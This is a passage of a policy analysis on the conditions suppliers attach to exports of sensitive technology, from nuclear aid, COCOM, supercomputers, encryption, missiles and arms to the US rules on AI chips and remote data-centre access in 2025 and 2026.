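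Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower category, sensitive assistance, which he defined as help with weapon design, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or a plant for enrichment or reprocessing. States that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states that did not. The record contains little more than a dozen transfers, but some had large effects. France helped Israel build its reprocessing plant at Dimona, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium. Of the ten countries that built a bomb, four (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) had sensitive help from abroad. Iraq and Libya also had some but failed to build one.

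Kroenig and Fuhrmann debated this in International Security in 2010. Kroenig objected that Fuhrmann had blamed ordinary civil cooperation for the effects of sensitive transfers, while Fuhrmann maintained that civil aid had an independent effect. Their studies partly address different questions, since Kroenig studied which countries obtain a bomb and Fuhrmann also studied which ones start trying. A reactor and trained physicists could plausibly encourage a government to start, while an enrichment plant matters more for whether it finishes, so both could be right. The evidence for the effect of sensitive help is still stronger because the mechanism is more direct, since nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

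In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested the NPT exchange itself, using project records since 1972 from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which gives members equipment and training for medicine, farming and energy. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to seek weapons. The finding concerned only this type of aid, not projects such as cancer clinics. It raises doubts about the theory behind Article IV, because the agency giving the help was also the one that inspects for diversion.

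In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller compared countries from 1954 to 2000 and found that those with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He agrees that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect, and give a country something to lose, because suppliers can cut off its fuel and reactor services. Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings can both be true, because an operating power programme ties a country to its suppliers in a way that a signed agreement or a small research reactor does not.

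All of these studies measure assistance, and none isolates the effect of the conditions attached to it. Fuhrmann's count, for example, gives the loose promise behind CIRUS the same weight as a strict post-1978 agreement. Even if aid raises the risk of proliferation, the conditions may have prevented several programmes or none. Comparing strict agreements with loose ones would not show whether conditions work, because the states that accept strict terms may be those that least want a bomb. The UAE, for example, had ruled out enrichment before it signed. Comparing the years before and after 1978 would not isolate the effect of conditions either, because many states joined the NPT and American sanctions law became tougher in the same period.

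Miller's earlier paper, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), comes closest to testing conditions backed by a penalty. It argues that sanctions look ineffective because people judge them by the countries that defied them. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by requiring the government to cut aid to states that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside accepted limits, or that tested a nuclear device. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states dependent on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start weapons programmes after that change. Sanctions mostly failed against programmes already under way, but leaders with much to lose had been deterred earlier and so were never sanctioned.

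His cases also show how a supplier uses civil trade as leverage. In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France while seeking American loans for a power reactor. The United States threatened to withhold the loans and warned that the wider security relationship was at risk, and South Korea cancelled the French purchase in 1976. Taiwan gave up reprocessing work under similar pressure. In 1988, after a scientist defected with evidence of continued weapons work, it shut down the research reactor involved. American troops protected South Korea, and Taiwan relied on American arms, so the nuclear exports were only part of what each could lose.

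Pakistan had less to lose, and the United States was inconsistent. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then restored the aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan kept enriching uranium throughout.

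## The conditions attached to computers, encryption and arms

Nuclear suppliers sell a small number of large plants, and material that inspectors can weigh. Computers, software and weapons sell in far greater numbers, and no international agency inspects them. Their suppliers have had to rely on the partner country's laws, promises by companies, or visits by the suppliers' own officials.

### COCOM and Section 5(k)

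In 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to coordinate their controls on trade with the Soviet bloc. COCOM had no treaty and no inspectors. Its members, which by the end were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland, agreed on lists of goods to control, and each applied the lists through its own law.

Soviet agencies could get around the lists by ordering American computers through trading companies in neutral countries such as Austria. Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress strengthened in the 1980s, gave neutral countries a reason to block such sales. If a non-member agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to COCOM's, the United States had to treat exports to it like exports to a member. That country's companies could then buy American technology with fewer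 individual licences and shorter waits.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, named Australia (not yet a member), New Zealand, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden as countries outside COCOM that already cooperated with the United States to varying degrees. By the time COCOM closed, US regulations listed seven "cooperating countries": Austria, Finland, Hong Kong, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. South Korea and Singapore had also negotiated but were not on the list.

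The main change these places made was to control foreign goods after they arrived. Under COCOM's certificate system, the buyer's government certified that the buyer had promised not to re-export the goods without permission, and its customs service could later confirm their arrival. Switzerland had quietly run such a system since 1951. Austria and Sweden tightened their laws in the mid-1980s to punish unauthorized re-export of foreign high technology. Hong Kong, then a British territory, applied COCOM's lists through its own licensing system. These duties covered every company in the country, and local customs officers and police enforced them.

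Congress also offered a larger reward: the United States would stop controlling almost all exports to countries that the president certified as having good enough export controls. By 1991 the executive branch had not certified any country, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Partners therefore got easier licensing, but they still needed licences, which the United States could refuse.

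Even COCOM members with comparable laws did not always enforce them. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. COCOM learned of the sales from an employee of a Japanese trading company years after the first delivery. Congress then barred the two firms from the American market for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors.

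COCOM closed in March 1994 because its target no longer existed. Six of the seven cooperating countries later joined its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Hong Kong, the seventh, could not join as a separate member, but a 1992 US law let it keep its access to sensitive technology after its return to China in 1997, for as long as the United States was satisfied that the technology was protected there. Washington withdrew this preferential treatment in 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. Hong Kong's export-control statutes had hardly changed, but Washington no longer trusted Beijing.

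### The Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Such a machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had already tested a nuclear device. The two governments took a year to reach even a tentative agreement on safeguards, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986.

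India asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, but in October 1987 the United States approved the single-processor XMP-14 instead, for $20 million (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). An Indian minister told parliament in a written answer that the smaller machine contained "exactly the same technology" (Rajya Sabha, 1987), which would mean the United States had limited the computing power it supplied but not the know-how.

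India also accepted strict limits on use. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the computer stayed under direct American security at the New Delhi weather centre until 1994 and was off limits to space and nuclear research. The limits evidently had some effect. In press reports reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray officials pointed to complaints in Indian newspapers about "American highhandedness" after aeronautical engineers could not get access to the computer. Cray had an interest in making the safeguards look strong, but the complaints came from the Indian side.

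Nobody has shown that India diverted the machine. But the safeguards required years of on-site supervision for one computer, and they gave India a reason to stop depending on American ones. In 1988 the Indian government founded a centre to develop supercomputers, and the centre produced its first, the PARAM, in 1991.

For later sales, the US Commerce Department could require a security safeguard plan, which the end user signed and the importing country's export-control authority sometimes certified. The requirement applied only to computers defined as supercomputers, and the United States kept raising the threshold for that definition. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a Cray computer that American officials at first refused to approve because no outsiders, including Americans, could visit the site. A Cray official said the machine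 was "going into a black hole". The United States then raised the threshold to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the total processing performance measure. The Israeli machine fell below the new threshold, so the government could approve the sale without a plan.

### The checks Congress required from 1998

According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the United States stopped requiring licences for most computer sales to civilian buyers in 1996 and left exporters to find out whether a customer did military work. The next year it emerged that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user had received American computers without a licence.

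Congress responded with a law that covered computers above 2,000 MTOPS going to about 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India, Israel and the UAE. For civilian sales up to 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to notify Commerce, and several agencies had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the sale needed a licence. After delivery, Commerce had to verify every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, licensed or not.

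GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined the first year or so. Of 938 proposed exports, the agencies let 828 go ahead and objected to 101. Only 16 of the 101 ended in an approved licence, and all 16 licences carried the same conditions:

- Nobody could re-export or retransfer the computer without Commerce's approval.
- The end user had to follow a security safeguard plan.
- The exporter had to verify delivery and installation.

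Commerce denied six licence applications and returned the other 79 without a decision, which blocked those sales unless the exporter applied again. Some exporters supplied a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

The inspections went less well. In the law's first year American companies exported 390 covered computers, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, about 27 percent. China received 191 and allowed a check on one. Citing sovereignty, it refused inspections of computers shipped before a June 1998 arrangement with Washington. Under that arrangement, an inspection depended on a Chinese end-user certificate, which American rules did not require exporters to obtain until the following year. The United States had required its officials to make checks that they could not make without China's consent, and had let the computers leave before it had that consent.

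Inspectors recorded the serial number and location, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of military ownership. Under their guidelines, they were also to note whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. Commerce reported all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning someone had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its approved use. One check, still open, had found that a distributor sold two computers to a military user, so the visits could detect diversion. They were much less useful for finding out what a computer in the right place was calculating. Johnson (2000), a GAO official testifying to the Senate, said that the checks helped to detect and deter physical diversion but, as traditionally conducted, did not verify end use.

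GAO's *Export Controls* of 1998 had already judged that the way the government carried out the checks reduced their value. It also found that countries of concern could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers free of restrictions. This gave the United States real bargaining power at the time, but that power was shrinking. Commerce warned GAO that faster and cheaper computers would soon make it impossible to visit every machine. GAO replied that the department had offered no analysis of when that would happen, but the trend was clear. The licensing threshold for civilian buyers in these countries rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, and in January 2002 the president raised the general threshold from 85,000 to 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 figure, according to GAO. A fixed threshold for AI chips, such as 12 million aggregate TPP, will face the same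 pressure to rise.

### Encryption and key recovery, 1996 to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key with more bits takes longer to guess. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Until 1996 the United States controlled the export of strong encryption under the same rules as weapons.

In November 1996 an executive order moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. A rule issued the next month let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to developing "key recovery". Key recovery means that a third party holds a spare key, or some other means of decrypting, which the police can obtain with a court order. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. The rule required no commitment from foreign governments.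 Commerce checked each company's commitment by reviewing its plan and then its progress every six months.

Dozens of companies filed plans, but few foreign customers wanted a product that American authorities might be able to unlock. Eleven cryptographers argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery* (1997) that large stores of spare keys would be costly to run and attractive to thieves. Buyers also had alternatives. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. For many other goods, US law treated foreign availability as a reason to lift controls. The 1996 order, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4604*, exempted encryption from those provisions and left the matter to the commerce secretary's discretion. This protected the condition from a legal challenge based on foreign availability, but it did not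 make the products easier to sell.

Meanwhile, 56-bit keys were becoming less secure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products that September. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

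People sometimes cite this episode as evidence that controls on AI models will fail too. The comparison holds for models with published weights, because a user can remove the developer's safeguards, much as an encryption user could avoid key recovery by first encrypting a message with another program.

The comparison with encryption is much weaker for hosted models. The safeguard runs on the provider's machines, so the customer cannot remove it, and the provider can tighten the terms for everyone at once. An encryption vendor in 1997 had no control over the copies it had sold. A rival to a leading AI model is also harder to build. A few programmers could write a strong encryption program from published research, but a rival model needs a great many advanced chips, which the supplier country may also control.

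Key recovery failed partly because it gave outsiders a way into the customer's secrets. A provider that logs a foreign ministry's questions to a hosted chatbot does something similar, so a logging condition gives the partner another reason to prefer an open model on its own servers. Whether the partner accepts the condition depends on how much better the hosted model is than the open one, and the supplier has to keep that lead for as long as it wants the condition to hold.

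### Missile technology

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among supplier countries to restrict exports of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Seven governments announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers complete systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and the plants that make them. Members should normally refuse to export the systems and should never export the plants. The second category includes many components and materials, and members decide case by case whether to export them.

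Where a transfer could contribute to a delivery system for such weapons, the guidelines require assurances from the recipient's government, not only from the buyer. The recipient may use the items only for the stated purpose and may not modify or copy them without the supplier's consent. The retransfer promise is unusually broad: "Neither the items nor replicas nor derivatives thereof" may go to anyone else without consent. It covers copies in general, so the supplier does not first need to define a special class of sensitive technology, as American nuclear law does. In the rare cases when a member exports a complete system, the promise must be a binding agreement between governments, and the supplier takes responsibility for ensuring that the recipient keeps to the stated use.

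The MTCR has no inspectors, so any checking falls to the supplier.

South Korea had already shown why a supplier would want to restrict modifications. In 1978 it tested a ballistic missile based on the Nike Hercules, an air-defence missile supplied by the United States. To keep American technical help, it agreed in 1979 to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres. The promise concerned capability, and South Korea had strong reasons to keep it because it depended on the United States for its defence. The limit rose to 300 kilometres in 2001 and 800 in 2012. The two governments ended it in 2021, by which time Washington wanted a better-armed ally against North Korea.

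The effect of China's promises depended on which missiles they covered. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, cutting off China's access to American satellites and fast computers. It lifted them in 1992 after China promised in writing to follow the MTCR's guidelines. The next year the United States concluded that China had shipped parts for its M-11 missile to Pakistan and imposed sanctions again. China said the M-11 fell outside the rules because its range was about 280 kilometres, while American officials said it would fly further with a lighter warhead. In 1994 China accepted the American interpretation, which covers any missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

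Suppliers can also reinterpret the terms. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, which it could do without any other member's agreement. The change was meant to let American companies sell more of them.

### Arms and the consent to retransfer

Countries that receive American weapons promise to use them only for authorized purposes, keep them secure, and obtain written American consent before passing them on. In 2023, for example, Denmark and the Netherlands needed Washington's permission before they could give Ukraine their F-16 fighters. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency gets these assurances from the recipient government before delivery, according to its *Golden Sentry End Use Monitoring*.

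A country that substantially violates the terms can lose access to further American weapons. The president can continue sales by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm US security, but Congress can override him with a joint resolution. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes these rules and the system meant to reveal violations.

That system has two programmes. The Pentagon runs Golden Sentry, which covers weapons transferred between governments. The State Department's defence trade policy office manages Blue Lantern, which covers weapons that companies sell abroad under licence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

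Most items under Golden Sentry get only routine monitoring, which requires American officials at the embassy to observe at least one item, or group of items, per country each quarter. GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025) found that seeing American equipment in a military parade can count. For one country, the database lists more than 480,000 routine items, and the embassy has one funded monitoring position. Enhanced monitoring covers 19 types of sensitive item, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices. Officials must count every one of these items by serial number each year and inspect the places that store them. One official told GAO that he checks the seals on missile containers and looks for tampering if a seal is broken.

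Even enhanced monitoring can break down in a war. By November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to Defense News' *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). In dangerous areas the Pentagon now lets partners count the items and report the results themselves.

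The greater weakness is in following up on reported problems. In February 2025 DSCA had records of 158 possible violations. Of these, 53 were still open, including 23 that were more than three years old. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had decided whether most of the others qualified for reporting. One report said that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated. In another case, a partner might have tampered with a weapon, and the government was considering sending it more weapons of a similar kind before finishing the investigation.

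GAO had also found in 2022 that Golden Sentry was not designed to detect use for unauthorized purposes. News reports or social media revealed twelve of the recorded incidents. CNN reported in 2019, for example, that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had passed American armoured vehicles to militias in Yemen. The United States continued to sell arms to both countries.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign buyers before licensing, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable. The unfavourable share was 30 percent in 2022, according to the Washington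 Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*, and more than a third in 2024.

Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out deals that may need a check, so these figures come from a sample that leans towards suspicious buyers. They do not mean that buyers diverted a quarter of American weapons. An unfavourable result also covers many problems besides diversion. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, followed by damaging information about a foreign party, with 29. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. The department can respond quickly by refusing the licence or removing the party from it. Taking either step against a trading company is easier than suspending arms sales to an ally.

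### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

In 2024 the United States applied the old COCOM idea to weapons. Congress had told the State Department to decide whether the export controls of Australia and the United Kingdom, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact, were comparable to its own. In August the department found that they were. Since 1 September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to trade most defence items without individual American licences, though technologies on an exclusion list still need them.

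Australia changed its law to qualify for the exemption. The new rules made it an offence to pass controlled defence technology to many foreign nationals inside Australia without a permit, or to resupply controlled goods and technology from one foreign country to another. Australian researchers objected that the rules would hinder work with foreign colleagues. The British government relied partly on its National Security Act of 2023, which made it a crime to disclose protected information to a foreign power. Both countries offered reciprocal exemptions. A comparable law alone is not enough, because the State Department also vets the foreign companies that want to use the exemption.

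Australia passed its law before it got the exemption, whereas BIS upgraded the UAE in July 2026 partly on the strength of a promise.

Canada's experience suggests that a supplier can enforce this kind of bargain. Canadian companies had long been able to import many American defence goods without a licence. In 1999 the State Department sharply cut this exemption after finding that some goods had reached countries such as Iran and China. Canadian industry wanted the exemption back, and Ottawa knew what it had to change to get it, so Canada created a programme to register companies and screen the people who handle controlled goods. The United States restored most of the exemption in 2001.

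| Condition | Check | Why it held or failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COCOM and Section 5(k): non-members adopt comparable export controls | The partner's own customs and police, with import certificates | Mostly held, because the duties were in domestic law and easier licensing continued year after year; ended for Hong Kong when Washington lost trust in Beijing |
| The Cray in India: weather work only, no nuclear or space research | American security at the site until 1994 | Apparently held for one machine, through constant supervision; India built its own computers |
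| Computer exports from 1998: approved user, no retransfer | A visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS | Largely failed: China refused visits, inspectors could not verify use, and ordinary computers overtook the threshold |
| Encryption: the company develops key recovery | Six-monthly reviews by the Commerce Department | Failed, because customers disliked it and could buy or copy alternatives |
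| MTCR: no modification, copying or retransfer without consent | Left to the supplier | Depended on the recipient's need for the supplier and on an agreed definition of the missile |
| Government-to-government arms: authorized use, security, consent to retransfer | Golden Sentry | Counting works for sensitive items in peacetime; misuse is hard to detect, and penalties for allies are rare |
| Licensed commercial arms: genuine buyer and stated use | Blue Lantern | Works best before delivery, when officials can still refuse the licence |
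| Australia and the UK: export laws comparable to American law | A State Department finding, plus vetting of each user | The partners changed their laws first; too recent to judge compliance |

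## The terms on AI chips and data centres since 2025

The 2024 contract between Microsoft and G42 was the first large American deal over AI chips. It did not require the partner state to change its laws in the way Australia had.

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had begun selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and it agreed to remove equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group. The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between the two companies covers compliance with trade and security law, responsible use of AI, and business integrity.

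Microsoft has described the agreement in public but has not published it. A joint committee of Microsoft and G42 is responsible for routine checking. The US government is not a party, so it could not take G42 to arbitration over a breach, though it can refuse Microsoft's next export licence. The UAE is not a party either, but its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, chairs G42. His role probably made the company's commitments more reliable, but only where the ruling family agreed with Washington.

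Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Newer licences allowed it to bring the equivalent of 60,400 more.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to set standing terms for AI exports to all countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), and also covered the weights of some closed models. The government meant to give the largest clusters to countries and companies "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words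 of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, could receive chips in those countries almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. The middle tier held all other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore, Israel and even some NATO members, such as Poland. BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until its chip total reached a ceiling, and then refuse them.

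| Who was buying | Limit | Roughly how many H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a middle-tier country | 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government had signed an assurance | Twice that ceiling | 100,000 |
| One operator with "national" approval | About 5 billion TPP in a country over the same period | 320,000 |
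| One operator with "universal" approval | No fixed number, but limits on the share of its computing power held abroad | – |

Only the doubled ceiling required a commitment from the partner government. The White House said the partner would have to align its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with American efforts. No government is known to have signed such a commitment before the rule was dropped.

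The rule offered more chips to operators than to governments. A government that signed an agreement with Washington gained another 50,000 H100s for its whole country, while a single operator that won national approval could install 320,000. A middle-tier government that only wanted more chips would therefore have done better to help one operator meet the security standard than to negotiate with Washington.

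That standard required approved operators to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest requirements that US agencies apply to unclassified cloud services. They also had to control entry to their sites, vet their staff and report regularly to BIS. An operator with universal approval had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the close partners, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS could have checked these shares against shipping records and the operators' own reports.

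Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that the tiers demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. BIS took another eighteen months to remove the text from its regulations. The rule therefore shows what one administration would have offered in return for a government's assurances, but not whether any government would have given them.

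The long gap left exporters unsure whether a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the code in US regulations for countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive the chips, but the guidance did not settle whether it could rent them from another company.

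### The Gulf agreements of 2025

The Trump administration preferred to bargain country by country. The UAE government itself made the promises in the May 2025 framework, but only announcements and summaries of it are public. News agencies reported that the preliminary terms allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies' data centres there. Under the Diffusion Rule, ordinary buyers in the UAE could have bought 100,000 H100s over three years, and only with a government assurance.

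The UAE's promise to finance matching data centres in the United States would not keep chips from Chinese customers, so it is not a non-proliferation commitment. But it is much easier to verify than a promise about diversion, because officials can see whether a data centre exists. Washington also appears to have enforced it first. BIS reportedly issued the first large licences under the deal in October 2025, after the UAE had set out plans for matching investments.

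Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI with the United States in November 2025. According to the White House, it gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems and protects the technology from foreign influence. The security and reporting duties attached to the chip approvals for HUMAIN and G42 fall on the two companies. The details of these duties are not public because US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have met them.

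Both Gulf deals therefore combine general promises by states with specific duties on operators, and only officials can compare the two. The United States and the UAE have a joint forum, the AI Acceleration Partnership. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the war had made its work "even more meaningful", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). He was praising an ally's courage, which makes the forum an awkward place to ask about missing chips.

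### An export programme, and the draft of March 2026

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of complete packages of American AI, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and name the countries they want to sell to. Chosen groups can get government help with loans and diplomacy. They must follow US export controls and explain how they will secure the package. These commitments come from the exporters, and the order requires none from the receiving government, although a subsidized package would have been a natural thing to offer in exchange for a government assurance.

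A draft rule that circulated in Washington in March 2026 would have asked for one. Press accounts describe conditions that rose with the size of the order:

- Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s would get a fairly simple review.
- Buyers planning larger clusters would need clearance before they applied for a licence. They might have to disclose their business model and let American officials visit the site.
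- If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have to give security assurances and invest in American AI.

The 35,000 chips approved for HUMAIN would have fallen in the middle of this scale. The Saudi government would not have had to give any assurance for HUMAIN's cluster, even though it owns the company.

The draft did not become law. In late February, BIS had sent the White House a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", which was supposed to replace the Diffusion Rule with "a more streamlined framework", according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal regulations. This was probably the same text. Press reports in mid-March said the Commerce Department had withdrawn it. The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November has no such scale.

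A scale based on order size limits the hardest negotiations to the few buyers who could train leading models, but it also gives buyers a reason to split their orders among several companies or stop just below a step. The draft counted chips per company in each country, so two state-owned firms with 150,000 GB300s each might have avoided the top step.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The rule that moved the UAE into a favoured group for export controls generally took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July. It also listed approved chip recipients, including G42 and Core42 for an initial 270 days.

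The UAE's public commitments remained as general as in 2025. The country already had a 2021 decree on goods subject to non-proliferation controls and a government office to administer it, but BIS did not make the upgrade conditional on a specific amendment to that decree.

The list tells BIS who should receive the chips. To learn what happens afterwards, BIS depends on the operators' records and on visits.

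Companies that are not on the list still need licences, but their applications have a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so BIS will grant them unless it finds a reason not to. The main benefit of being on the list is therefore speed and certainty. In return, the United States gives up the ability to attach conditions to each shipment to listed recipients, who will probably buy most of the chips. For these recipients, BIS has to rely on the general rules and its power to change the list.

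### The remote-access rule

BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it has been in force since 19 November. The announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided over it. The rule requires no commitments from partner governments and places most of the duties on exporters and data-centre operators.

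Under the central provision, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with a parent company there. There are 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count that The Vanguard USA cites.

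One H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips,

or about 750 in round numbers. It is lower for newer chips. A GB300 processor can perform roughly 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, and three racks are already too many.

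For training, 750 H100s are not many. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 percent of that. Together they would complete about 2 × 10^24 operations in three months. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take this cluster over ten years. The limit therefore allows ordinary cloud use and the training of modest models, but not of a leading one. The old rule's allowance for small buyers was more than twice as large, though it covered chips shipped to a buyer, while this limit covers access over a network.

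BIS anticipated that operators might split the capacity, so it adds up the computing power that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers", which share work or resources, even if only through software. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to use all the chips for one large training run without linking the data centres, but it could still run finished models on them for its customers.

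An older control covers some smaller sites. BIS now says that a licence has always been required for chips supplied on behalf of a restricted company, even if the company never receives them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this includes a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A site with 500 H100s rented mainly to one Chinese customer could therefore be in violation, even though it is well below 12 million TPP. BIS advises companies that understood the old control differently to report themselves.

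The rule also covers intermediaries. If a start-up in Thailand rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or to provide AI models to one, that computing power counts towards the limit. The data-centre operator may not know about either arrangement, since its own customer is Thai.

### Who has to ask, and what they have to ask

To deal with such cases, exporters must collect know-your-customer records that show whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

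Lawyers differ on what happens when a data centre cannot or will not answer an exporter's questions. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule to mean that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman describe the lack of an answer as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping, which it might be able to do with evidence from elsewhere. On either reading, it would be reckless to ship to an operator that refuses to answer, so foreign operators have a strong reason to keep good records even though they have made no promises to the United States.

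Exporters must tell recipients that switching to a restricted use after delivery, such as serving a large Chinese customer with spare capacity, will require BIS authorization.

Operators that were already serving restricted companies when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face future export restrictions. This applies to any operator providing a "significant" volume of computing power, a term the rule does not define. Lawyers assume it means something like the 12 million limit, but a cautious operator renting 600 H100s to Chinese customers will still find it hard to decide whether to apply.

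The rule exempts one type of use. A data centre may exceed the limit without a licence if it serves restricted companies only with "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not apply to any system that generates new content. It relies on a promise about end use, which the rule itself checks only with a form. Recommendation models run on the same chips as chatbots, and an operator that rents out bare machines may be unable to tell which one a customer is running.

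### Five more licence countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, how many chips, and to whom. The exemption does not cover the data-centre limit, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive the chips without a licence but cannot freely rent 800 H100s to Chinese customers.

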